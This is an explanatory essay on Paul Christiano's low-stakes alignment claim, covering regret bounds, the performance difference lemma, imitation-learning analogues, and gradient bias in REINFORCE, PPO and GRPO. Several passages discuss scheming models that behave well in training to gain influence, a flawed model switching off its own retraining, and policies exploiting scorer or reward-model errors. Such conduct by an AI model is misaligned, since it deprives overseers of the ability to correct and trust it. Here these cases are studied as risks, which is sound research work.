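# Does reinforcement learning on exact utilities produce aligned behaviour?

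## The claim and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, today usually a neural network, by trial and error. The system produces an output, the output receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, worry that the scores will not match what people want. In "Low-stakes alignment", a post from April 2021, Paul Christiano set that worry aside to see which difficulties would remain. He assumed that developers could compute exactly how much good or harm every possible output would do, and claimed that ordinary reinforcement learning on those numbers would do almost as well as an aligned model, provided that no handful of outputs could matter much.

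Christiano was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him later that year. He had finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then worked at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. The claim has the form of a result in learning theory, an upper bound on how much a learner loses in total relative to some standard.

### The training loop

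Each training step starts with an input, such as a user's question or a half-finished piece of software. The policy is the rule that gives each possible output a probability for that input, and the computer randomly draws one output according to those probabilities. The output gets its score, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that should raise the average score. The process then repeats with a new input. Training is online if this loop keeps running while people use the system, using the inputs they send.

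Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a policy responds to an input with reply A 70% of the time and reply B 30% of the time, and A is worth 2 units and B is worth 5, its expected utility on that input is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5, or 2.9. Moving probability from A to B raises the expected utility, up to a maximum of 5 when the policy always gives B.

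Most tasks run over many steps. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, states the goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where a reward is the score for a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, often with later rewards counting for less, so it depends on how the later choices go. A strong opening in chess is worth little to a weak player who has to finish the game alone. Christiano's utilities differ from returns because they assume that an aligned model makes all the later choices.

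In the simplest version of the loop, which researchers call a contextual bandit, an output affects its own reward but not the inputs that follow. In one of Murphy's examples, web advertising, the input is the page someone is viewing, the output is an advertisement, and the aim is to get clicks. A model that writes software for a company is different because the code it writes today affects the requests it gets next month. Christiano dealt with this by making the score of a single output account for the whole future.

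Regret is the total shortfall against some reference policy. In *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024), the reference is a player who picks the best action in every round, and an algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. Despite the name, total regret can keep growing forever, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Christiano's reference is an aligned model, M*, that is about as capable as the model in training. Without the condition on capability, the comparison would not distinguish a misaligned model from a weak one.

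### Outer and inner alignment

The usual vocabulary for what can go wrong in training comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Programmers train a system on an objective that is supposed to capture their goal. Making the objective match the goal is the outer alignment problem. Training may also produce a network that itself searches for outputs that do well by some internal objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. Training finds this internal objective without anyone writing it down, and selects it only for working on the training inputs, so it may differ from the training objective. Making the two agree is the inner alignment problem.

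Their toy example is an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. In training, all the doors happen to be red, so an agent that learns to head for red things scores as well as one that learns to head for doors. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that learned to head for red things may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door, even though the reward was correct throughout.

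Christiano described his work at the time as roughly outer alignment, the search for a good objective. But he thought the term was too vague to support theory, because it does not specify how good the objective has to be, or on which inputs. He considered the split between inner and outer problems useful for intuition but a poor way to divide the work, and he proposed the low-stakes setting as a more precise substitute.

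### The claim

A model receives inputs `x[t]`, for steps t from 1 to T, and answers each with an output `y[t]`. The exact utility `U[t](y)` is the expected utility if somebody makes the model output y at step t and the model is aligned at every step after that. Two further numbers describe the setting:

- The stakes, ρ (rho), are a cap on how far the utilities of any two outputs at the same step can differ.
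- The latency, k, is the delay before training can respond. Developers can train on all the data up to step t before the model has to choose at step t + k. If a model gives a thousand outputs a day and its developers retrain it every night, k is about a thousand.

The low-stakes goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of an aligned model's, where O(...) means "at most some constant multiple of". Christiano claimed that developers who could compute `U[t](y)` exactly would meet this goal by online reinforcement learning with stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, which takes many small steps to reduce a loss. Here a lower loss means a higher utility. The loss has to be an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected utility, meaning that its average over samples is right even if single samples are far off. Christiano argued this for k = 1 and thought larger values made little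 difference.

The bound grows with the square root of the number of outputs, T, so the maximum average loss per output falls as T increases. If ρ, k and the unknown constant are all 1, the model loses at most 100 units against M* over 10,000 outputs, or 0.01 per output. Over a million outputs it loses at most 1,000, or 0.001 per output. Higher latency loosens the bound. A model cannot lose more than ρ per output, or ρT in total, so the bound is informative only once T exceeds roughly k². For the model with nightly retraining, that takes about a million outputs, or close to three years of use.

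Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use the claim in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sketches the argument a developer might one day make that an AI research agent is safe to use inside the company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The agent's scores come from debates between AI systems, with a human or a simulated human as judge. These scores are not exact, so Buhl and colleagues assume that even a well-trained agent errs in some fraction ε′ of cases. They suggest that the bound would then become O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

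The added term grows in proportion to T. With ρ, k and the constants at 1 as before, and one error in a hundred, the loss over a million outputs could be 1,000 units from slow learning and 10,000 from the remaining errors. Perfect scores matter to Christiano's claim because they are supposed to eliminate the larger loss.

### Why Christiano posed it

He did not expect anyone to compute these utilities. Which of two decisions is better may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. He wrote that a realistic aim would be to do as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation, judged by what one can reasonably believe at the time.

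The assumption was meant to divide the problem. If a perfect objective is enough when stakes are low, then the main difficulty left in the low-stakes setting is finding a good objective, and researchers can work on that without also having to prevent rare catastrophes. This division depends on retraining. A model may behave badly for a while on unfamiliar inputs, but developers collect the new data and train on it, and low stakes keep the harm in the meantime small. This doesn't work if the model's first serious failure is to shut down the retraining.

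Christiano also liked that "low stakes" describes the problem a system faces. An alternative assumption, that the model is trying to maximise the true reward, is about the model and grants part of what a solution should deliver. It is also hard to define precisely, because several rules for new inputs can fit the same training rewards. He admitted that his own version was not perfectly clean, since the utilities `U[t](y)` depend partly on the training procedure.

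A low-stakes situation can still be dangerous. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people did not understand the pieces, even though each decision on its own would matter very little. Buhl and colleagues think the assumption that stakes are low will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems, though it might hold for early ones that do alignment research under careful conditions.

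### What the claim relies on

Christiano stated some of the conditions outright, put others in parentheses and left a few to the set-up. In plain words they are:

- Developers can compute the utility of any output exactly.
- Training samples outputs from the model's own current policy, and the loss built from those samples is right on average.
- The policy sometimes acts at random, so that outputs it does not favour still get tried.
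- Each utility is an expectation given the state of the world just before the model chooses. All the outputs at a step are scored against that same state.
- The loss is convex, which means roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate hollows in which training could settle. The losses of neural networks are not like this.
- The aligned comparator M* stays fixed. In Christiano's own argument it changes along with the model in training.
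- Stakes are low: ρk is small next to the total value in play, and no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources.

The standard theorem that Christiano appealed to requires both the convex loss and the fixed comparator. He argued informally that something similar should hold for neural networks, as long as M* is not much harder for gradient descent to find than an unaligned model.

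### What "recovering aligned behaviour" could mean

Christiano's claim is about the total utility. Summarising it as "exact utilities recover aligned behaviour" would be ambiguous, because that phrase could also refer to the policy or to the model's motives.

A policy's total can stay close to M*'s without the policy converging to an aligned one. For example, a model could choose as M* would except at steps whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), where it picks the worst output available. There are at most √T perfect squares among the first T steps, and each mistake lowers the total by at most ρ, so the model stays within the bound even though its mistakes only become rarer and never stop. A real network is unlikely to fail on this schedule, but the same arithmetic applies to any failures that become rarer at this rate.

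The reward determines a model's motives even less directly. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which internal patterns reinforcement learning tends to strengthen, describes several motives that could all earn top scores in training. A model might want the reward itself. It might want some distant outcome and behave well in training to gain the influence it needs, which alignment researchers call scheming. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow drives that together produce the best-scoring behaviour. When the reward is flawed, the developers' intended motives are at a disadvantage, because a model that has them passes up rewards it could get by misbehaving. Exact utilities would remove that disadvantage but would not favour the intended motives over the others, since all of these models could produce the same outputs and get the same scores.

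The follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the difference matters because models that behave identically in training can act very differently once in use. It also concedes that the selection model leaves out goals an AI system might develop through its own reflection, even though that reflection could turn out to be the main source of its motives.

Buhl and colleagues are more hopeful about inferring motives from behaviour. They think that, given a theorem capping the error rate, one should in practice put "significant weight" on the system being close to fully aligned in its intentions. They offer this as a judgement and do not derive it. Christiano's bound does not depend on that judgement. If the bound holds, a scheming model does no worse than M* as long as it keeps choosing the outputs with the highest utility. If it stops, the loss is at most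 ρ per output until training corrects it.

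## What the exact utility of an output measures

The exact utility `U[t](y)` assumes aligned choices after step t, so unlike the return used in ordinary reinforcement learning, it does not depend on the trained model's own later choices.

Suppose a model maintaining a company's software can either restructure a messy program or apply a small patch. Restructuring is worth 10 if competent work follows, but only 2 if the job is abandoned halfway, as this model tends to do. The patch is worth 6 either way. Training on returns would teach the model to patch. Training on exact utilities would teach it to restructure and, at the later steps, to finish the job.

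The loss from a lasting failure also appears at different steps in returns and exact utilities. Suppose a model's first output opens a leak that loses 1 unit a day, and the model ignores it for 100 days, although one output would close it. The return for the first output includes the whole loss of 100 units. Its exact utility is only 1 unit lower than it would have been without the leak, because an aligned model would have closed the leak the next day. Each further day of neglect then loses another unit, so the exact utilities also include a total loss of 100 units.

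### From single steps to the total

Christiano's derivation generalises this bookkeeping. Here `y*[t]` is what M* would output where the model outputs `y[t]`, and the steps run from 0 to T.

1. `U[0](y*[0])` is the value of aligned choices throughout. M* makes the first choice, and the definition of U supplies aligned choices after it.
2. `U[T](y[T])` is the utility that people actually get. The model has made every choice, and no later ones remain.
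3. `U[t+1](y*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t])`. Both sides describe the same course of events, in which the model chooses up to step t and an aligned model chooses from step t+1 on.
4. The total loss is therefore the sum of `U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t])` over all steps. By line 3, the amount subtracted at each step cancels the amount added at the next, which leaves only `U[0](y*[0]) − U[T](y[T])`.

This is a telescoping sum. Suppose aligned choices throughout a three-step task would be worth 10. The model's first output reduces that value by 1, its second is as good as M*'s, and its third reduces the value by another 2.

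| Step t | `U[t](y*[t])` | `U[t](y[t])` | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Each row starts from the value where the row above ended. The result is 7, and the regret is 3, which is both the sum of the last column and the difference between 10 and 7. Christiano's post makes a sign error when it writes the regret as `U[T](y[T]) − U[0](y*[0])`, which would be −3, and then equates it with the positive sum.

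The equality in line 3 holds only on average. `U[t](y[t])` is an expectation taken before the outcome of step t is known, while `U[t+1](y*[t+1])` takes that outcome into account. Suppose the prospects after the first output are either 11 or 7, with equal probability. The second row then starts at 11 or 7 instead of 9, and the same mistakes lead to a final utility of 9 or 5. The average result is still 7 and the average regret still 3, but luck can make a single run better or worse.

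U must also assume the same aligned model at every step. In Christiano's set-up, M* improves along with the model in training, so `U[0]` must already account for all of M*'s later improvements.

### The performance difference lemma

In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved a version of this sum for any two policies, now called the performance difference lemma. The lemma uses three quantities. The value of a state is the expected reward from there on under a given policy. The state-action value is the expected reward if the agent first takes a given action and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action is the state-action value minus the value of the state, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice.

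According to the lemma, the difference in performance between a new policy and an old one equals the sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions in the states it reaches. Each advantage is calculated as if the old policy made all later choices. Kakade and Langford's proof starts from the new policy's total reward, then adds and subtracts the old policy's value at every state along the way. After regrouping, each step contributes its reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one, which on average is an advantage.

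Their version gives later rewards less weight. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025), which applies the lemma to language models that revise code over several turns, uses a version for T steps with equal weights:

`J(π) − J(π′) = Σ E[A(s[t], a[t])]`

Here J is a policy's expected total reward, the states s and actions a come from π, and the advantage A assumes that π′ makes the later choices. If π is the trained model and π′ is M*, the state-action value becomes `U[t](y)`, apart from utility gained before step t, which is the same for every output and cancels. The value of the state becomes the average of `U[t]` over M*'s outputs. The lemma, with its sign reversed, then gives Christiano's sum. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) interprets the lemma as a form of credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many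 choices was responsible for a result.

The lemma is harder to apply to returns. Returns measure advantages with the trained model making the later choices, and the lemma then needs those advantages in the states that the better policy would visit, which the trained model may rarely reach. One of Kakade and Langford's examples is a chain of states with a goal at the end. In each state, two actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. If the chain has length 50, an agent that chooses at random needs about 10^15 steps on average to reach the goal, and until then its returns give no information about which direction is right. An exact utility would favour the right direction from the first step, because it measures each action with a competent player making the later choices.

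### Learning from an expert's costs

One existing algorithm from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from an expert's behaviour, trains on nearly the same score. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced its predecessor, DAgger. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and training makes the learner more likely to do the same. The analysis uses the telescoping sum to compare runs in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest, changing t by one at a time.

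Agreement with an expert is a crude target. A learner that drives near a cliff could achieve it by driving straight off, since the expert's choice from then on is simply to go straight. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use this example to motivate AggreVaTe, which works with costs instead:

1. The learner performs the task up to a randomly chosen step.
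2. It tries out some action there.
3. The expert takes over until the end, and the algorithm records the total cost from the trial action onward.
4. Training adjusts the policy towards actions with low recorded costs, usually on the data from all rounds so far.

If costs are negative utilities, the number recorded in step 3 is a sample of `U[t](y)` with the expert in place of the aligned model. SEARN, an older algorithm, lets the current policy finish the run, so it trains on something much closer to a return. But Ross and Bagnell say that people who use SEARN usually substitute the expert's cost.

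They prove that, with enough data and enough rounds, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T times ε_class. Here ε_class is the average extra cost per step of the best policy the learner can represent, compared with always taking the lowest-cost action, in the situations that came up in training. If the learner can represent a policy that always takes the lowest-cost action, this bound is zero.

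AggreVaTe can even do better than the expert it learns from. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it as one approximate step of policy iteration, a procedure that picks the best action in every state, assuming the old policy takes over afterwards. Training on exact utilities can improve on M* in the same way. When an output has higher utility than M*'s own, training favours it and the regret for that step is negative. But the improvement extends only one step, because the utility assumes that M* takes over afterwards. If a research project succeeds only when two unusual ideas follow one another, and M* would never produce the second, then the first adds nothing to the score.

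Scoring actions as if a skilled successor will take over can also mislead a weak learner. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, a driver can take a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides or a longer, safe one. The expert drives the narrow road quickly and without accidents, but no policy available to the learner can. The narrow road scores better when the expert drives the rest of the way, so the learner takes it and eventually falls, even though it could have learned to reach the goal by the longer road. The telescoping sum is still correct. Turning onto the narrow road adds no loss, and the whole loss comes at the later steps where the learner goes over the edge, which further training cannot remove.

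Christiano's comparator should avoid this problem, because M* is only about as capable as the model in training. If the model could never learn to drive the narrow road, neither could M*, and the exact utility of turning onto it would be low. This depends on what "as capable" means. If M* is a model that training could never produce, it might be able to drive the narrow road even though the model in training could never learn to, and the exact utility of turning onto it would again be high.

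### Stakes and recoverability

The stakes ρ also have a counterpart in imitation learning. Ross and colleagues assumed that if the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over, the total cost is at most u higher than if the expert had acted throughout. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations it reaches, its total cost over T steps is then at most uTε above the expert's. Later papers call Ross and colleagues' assumption recoverability. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) says that a single-step deviation can "at most cost the expert a fixed constant".

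Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, define H as a cap on the difference between the value of any action and the average value of the expert's own actions. Christiano's ρ is a cap on the difference in value between any two outputs. If both caps are as tight as possible, H is at most ρ and ρ is at most 2H. For example, if M*'s outputs are worth 5 on average and the possible outputs range from 2 to 8, H is 3 and ρ is 6. If M* always picks the best output, H and ρ are equal. H also has to hold for a whole class of possible value functions, because an imitation learner does not know the true one, whereas with exact utilities there is only one function to consider.

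So ρ matches recoverability to within a factor of two, and the results on recoverability help show what low stakes means. Swamy and colleagues give two extreme cases. In the first, an agent that has gone off course can get back with one move. H is 1, although an agent that never makes that move loses something at every remaining step, as with the leak. In the second, one wrong step takes the agent over a cliff for good, so H is as large as the number of steps, T. In that case ρ is about T, and Christiano's bound, which is proportional to ρ√T, is higher than the most the model could lose.

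*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) also covers the cases in between. If the expert needs several steps to recover from a mistake, DAgger's worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of steps. If recovery is impossible, the loss can grow with T² for every algorithm the paper considers. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) points out that DAgger's guarantee is then no better than that of copying recorded demonstrations.

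Low stakes therefore mean that an aligned model could take over after any single output with little loss of utility, but the damage can still become large if no aligned model takes over. For example, a flawed model might output a command that switches off its own retraining. `U[t]` assumes that the model is aligned from the next step on, and an aligned model hardly needs retraining, so the command may lower the exact utility very little. In reality, the flawed model stays in charge and can lose up to ρ at every step that follows. Small utility differences alone do not rule this out, so Christiano also has to require that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process.

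### What exactness would require

AggreVaTe gets its scores by handing the task to a real expert. Nobody can do this for exact utilities, because the expert would have to be M*, the model that training is supposed to produce. Also, only one output per step takes effect, so the utilities of the others concern events that never happen. Exact scores would require correctly predicting what would follow each output if M* existed and were in control, and correctly judging how good those consequences would be.

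Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at DeepMind, discussed that last part with Christiano when he summarised the post for his newsletter. Shah suggested the alternative assumption, that the model is trying to maximise the true reward. He answered Christiano's objection about new inputs by proposing a reward function that gives a value to every possible state of the environment, which leaves only one correct way to extend it. Christiano asked what form these states would take, and how anyone would specify a reward that takes the state of the world as input.

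Shah conceded that his version assumed away the complications of an AI system being part of the world it acts on, and he suspected that the low-stakes setting mostly assumed them away too. Christiano answered that low stakes are a plausible empirical assumption under which the reward happens to be safe from tampering. He was more worried about assuming a sharp boundary between agent and world, because then he no longer knew what kinds of objects he was reasoning about.

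Christiano's utilities require less than a reward over all world states in one respect, because developers need them only for the outputs at steps that actually occur. Shah came to like the low-stakes setting for a similar reason, because the reward has to be good enough only on the examples the system trains on. But `U[t](y)` is an average over possible futures, so calculating it requires deciding how good each future is. The assumption of exact utilities takes the result of this calculation as given, without anyone having to carry it out.

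Christiano's more realistic aim was to match M* in subjective expectation. For this he referred to his earlier post, *Towards formalizing universality*, which tries to define when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. No one can meet the obvious standard, which is to be more accurate about every quantity, because learning something true can make some estimates less accurate. For example, a forecaster who learns that air pressure is falling may raise her estimate of the chance of rain from 30% to 70%, which makes it less accurate if the day stays dry.

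The post replaces this with a definition that depends on an observer. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, and 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for those of two other parties. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about what the two parties believe,

`𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ]`

Whatever the observer learns about the two parties' opinions, her best guess at X is what she expects the first party's estimate of X to be.

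For training, the scorer should dominate the model. Otherwise the model can exploit what the scorer does not know. If it copies a story from a book the scorer has never read, the scorer will rate the story as original, and a score that is reasonable given the scorer's beliefs will reward plagiarism. Dominance would remove that worry from the observer's point of view, but it is a weaker guarantee than exactness. The observer does not expect the model to do worse than M*, though she could be wrong, and somebody with different knowledge might not trust the scorer.

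The telescoping sum also works for subjective scores, as long as the scorer does not expect to revise its scores in a particular direction. The sum then gives the scorer's estimate of the loss, which can differ from the actual loss. If the scorer always overrates the model's outputs by 0.01 and rates M*'s correctly, the model can match M* on every score and still be 0.01 worse at every step. The total shortfall grows in proportion to T, as does the term for remaining errors in Buhl and colleagues' version of the bound.

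Even a perfect score could be impractical. If each one took weeks of expert work, developers would probably obtain scores for some outputs, train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the rest, and train the policy on the predictions. A reward model may be accurate on familiar outputs but badly wrong on strange ones, and training a policy to get high predictions will tend to lead it to the strange ones. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. When researchers adjust a picture to maximise a classifier's confidence that it shows a dog, the result does not look like a real dog.

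Developers can get exact scores for the policy's new outputs and retrain the reward model on them. This fixes each error only after the policy has exploited it, which is too late if the first exploit is catastrophic or prevents the retraining. Low stakes rule out both cases, so the loss from an exploited error is at most ρ per output until the next round of retraining. However, low stakes do not limit how many different errors the policy can find.

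Developers could also do without a reward model by picking one output in a hundred at random, computing its exact score, and giving that score a hundred times the weight. The estimates would still be right on average, but each one would be much noisier.

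## The training step: sampling an output and estimating the gradient

Even with exact utilities, the training algorithm still has to turn them into changes to the network's parameters. *Low stakes alignment* requires only that the loss be an unbiased estimate of expected utility. The simplest such estimate is the utility of the output the model samples. This is right on average, but its gradient is zero because the parameters only affect how likely each output is. If the sampled output is worth 7, it is still worth 7 after a small change to the parameters. Training therefore needs a loss whose gradient is right on average, whether or not its value is too.

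### The REINFORCE estimator

Take a single input, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to output y. The expected utility is `J = Σ π(y) U(y)`, summed over all possible outputs. Only π(y) depends on the parameters, so the gradient is

`∇J = Σ U(y) ∇π(y)`

where ∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to each parameter. Sampling can estimate a sum if each term is multiplied by its probability, and here that factor is missing. The derivative of a logarithm supplies it. Since `∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y)`, one can replace `∇π(y)` with `π(y) ∇log π(y)`:

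`∇J = Σ π(y) U(y) ∇log π(y)`

The policy gradient is the average of `U(y) ∇log π(y)` over outputs drawn from the policy. The computer can therefore draw one output, multiply its utility by the gradient of its log-probability, and get an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. In code, the loss is usually `−U(y) log π(y)`, with U(y) treated as a constant. This loss has the right gradient on average, although its value means little.

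In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) named this method REINFORCE. He proved that, for networks that choose their outputs at random, the average update equals the learning rate times the gradient of expected utility if all parameters share that rate. The method doesn't require differentiating the utility, so the utility can come from a process that nobody could write down as an equation.

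Williams also gave a version for tasks in which a single reward arrives after many steps. He found it especially slow, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything the network did. Exact utilities avoid this between outputs by scoring each one separately, but the problem remains within a long output. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the update applies the output's score equally to every token. If a good answer contains a mistake that the model later corrects, the update makes the mistake more likely along with the rest.

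### A policy with two outputs

Suppose a softmax policy outputs A, which has utility 0, with probability 0.9 and B, which has utility 1, with probability 0.1. A softmax policy computes a number called a logit for each output and makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact gradient for each logit as the output's probability times the difference between its utility and the expected utility. The expected utility here is 0.1, so the gradient for B's logit is 0.1 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.09.

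The policy samples B with probability 0.1, which gives a gradient estimate of 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9. Otherwise it samples A, whose utility is 0, so the estimate is 0. The average estimate is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which equals the exact gradient, although no single sample gives that value.

Now suppose B's probability is only 0.001. The estimate is 0.999 once in a thousand draws on average, and 0 otherwise. It is still unbiased, but there is a 37% chance that 1,000 draws contain no B, in which case the policy does not change. The standard deviation of the estimate, which measures how far single samples typically are from the average, rises from 3 times the true gradient to about 32 times.

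The true gradient has also shrunk, from 0.09 to about 0.001, because the softmax formula multiplies by the output's probability, so even an algorithm that used the exact gradient would start slowly. The natural policy gradient removes this factor and raises each logit in proportion to the output's utility, however unlikely the output is. Estimating that update from samples requires dividing the sampled output's utility by the output's probability, which gives 1,000 for B once in a thousand draws. Mei and colleagues prove that this estimate is also unbiased, but its variance, the square of the standard deviation, grows without limit as the probability falls, while the ordinary estimate stays bounded. The natural version can end up permanently on a worse output, so unbiasedness alone does not show which method is safer.

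### Baselines

The variance also depends on the zero point of the utility scale, which should not matter. If A is worth 100 and B is worth 101, B is still better by 1 and the true gradient is unchanged at 0.09. But 90% of the time the policy draws A, and the estimate for B's logit is 100 × (−0.1), or −10, which pushes B down hard. The other 10% of the time it draws B, and the estimate is 101 × 0.9, or 90.9, which pushes B up.

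The remedy is to subtract a number b, called a baseline, from the utility before multiplying. This adds `−b ∇log π(y)` to the estimate, and the average of that term is zero:

`Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0`

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients cancel. For the example, three baselines give:

| Baseline | Estimate if A | Estimate if B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
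| 0 | −10 | 90.9 | 0.09 | 30.27 |
| 100.1 (the expected utility) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 100.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

Any baseline between the two utilities makes every update favour B. Williams pointed out that without a baseline, a policy with two outputs and only positive rewards takes a kind of biased random walk and may end up always choosing the worse output. The baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate is generally not the expected utility, and is harder to estimate. In the example, finding it requires the probabilities and utilities of both outputs, which are enough to calculate the gradient directly.

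The baseline must not depend on the sampled output, because b could then no longer be factored out of the sum. In the extreme case, using the sampled output's own utility as the baseline makes every update zero. A common choice in language-model training is to draw several outputs for the same input and compare each one's utility with the average of the others. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that using the average of the whole group of G outputs instead only multiplies every difference by (G − 1)/G, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

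### Summing over all the outputs

Christiano assumes that developers can compute the utility of every possible output, so in principle they could calculate the whole sum `Σ π(y) U(y) ∇log π(y)` instead of estimating the gradient from a sample. This would remove the noise that comes from sampling outputs. The model would still have to produce one output to act on.

Ciosek and Whiteson (2018) develop this idea in *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* for tasks with continuous actions, such as simulated robot control, where the sum becomes an integral. They prove that the full calculation has lower variance than the single-sample estimate with any baseline that depends only on the state, unless the single-sample terms have no variance. Their method uses a learned estimate of each action's value, so errors in that estimate carry over into the gradient, which would not happen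 with exact utilities.

The sum is easy to compute over a few dozen possible outputs but infeasible for text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. Treating each token as a separate output would reduce this to 50,000 utilities at each position, but computing each one would mean assuming that an aligned model writes the rest of the text. In practice, developers sample outputs and use them to estimate the gradient. Averaging the estimates from G independent draws divides the variance by G.

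### Where current training departs from the scheme

The usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models modify REINFORCE to make training faster or more stable. Several of these changes make the gradient estimate wrong on average. Exact utilities would not correct this, because the errors arise after the outputs are scored.

The first change is clipping, which comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017). To save computation, PPO makes several updates from each batch of outputs. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch, so PPO multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, within a limit. The formula in *BAPO* (2025) shows that a token from a better-than-average output stops contributing once its probability has risen by a set fraction, often about 20%, and a token from a worse-than-average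 output stops once its probability has fallen by a set fraction. With a 20% limit, a token from a better-than-average output that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops contributing to updates from that batch after reaching 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 can never reach its limit, because that would be a probability of 1.08.

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect by analysing purely random rewards. Without clipping, such rewards do not, on average and to a first approximation, change the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. With clipping, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, at least for policies that put most of their probability on a few tokens, as trained language models do. Plain REINFORCE would avoid this bias, but Park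 and colleagues describe it as less stable and less sample-efficient.

Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, and some researchers have attributed this gain to clipping. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, lists two other explanations. One is that the model had already seen the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. The other is that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and that how much a model gains depends on how strong it already is. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), one group found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. So clipping can shift a policy even when the rewards carry no information, but it may not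 have caused the gain in accuracy.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero reasoning model, draws a group of answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. This subtraction is harmless, but GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that both divisions bias the gradient.

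Dividing by length gives each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer a tenth of the penalty it would get in an equally wrong 100-token answer. Training therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the correct ones. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, their version that leaves out both divisions. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers on test questions much shorter, without reducing accuracy. Because the experiment removed both divisions at once, it does not measure their separate effects, but the longer wrong answers under GRPO match the expected effect of dividing by length. Liu and colleagues also found division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula does not contain it.

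Dividing by the standard deviation changes the goal. Bay and Yearick explain that if rewards are 0 or 1 and a question's success rate is p, GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. A small gain in p is then weighted by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5%. Losing two percentage points on a question at 50% to gain one point on a question at 5% would therefore improve GRPO's objective, even though it lowers the total number of correct answers.

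For exact utilities, the distortion could be much larger. If the answers to one question are worth 0 or 1 and the answers to another are worth 0 or 1,000, dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in scale. Christiano's regret adds up utilities over all steps, so a method that ignores the stakes at each step optimises the wrong total.

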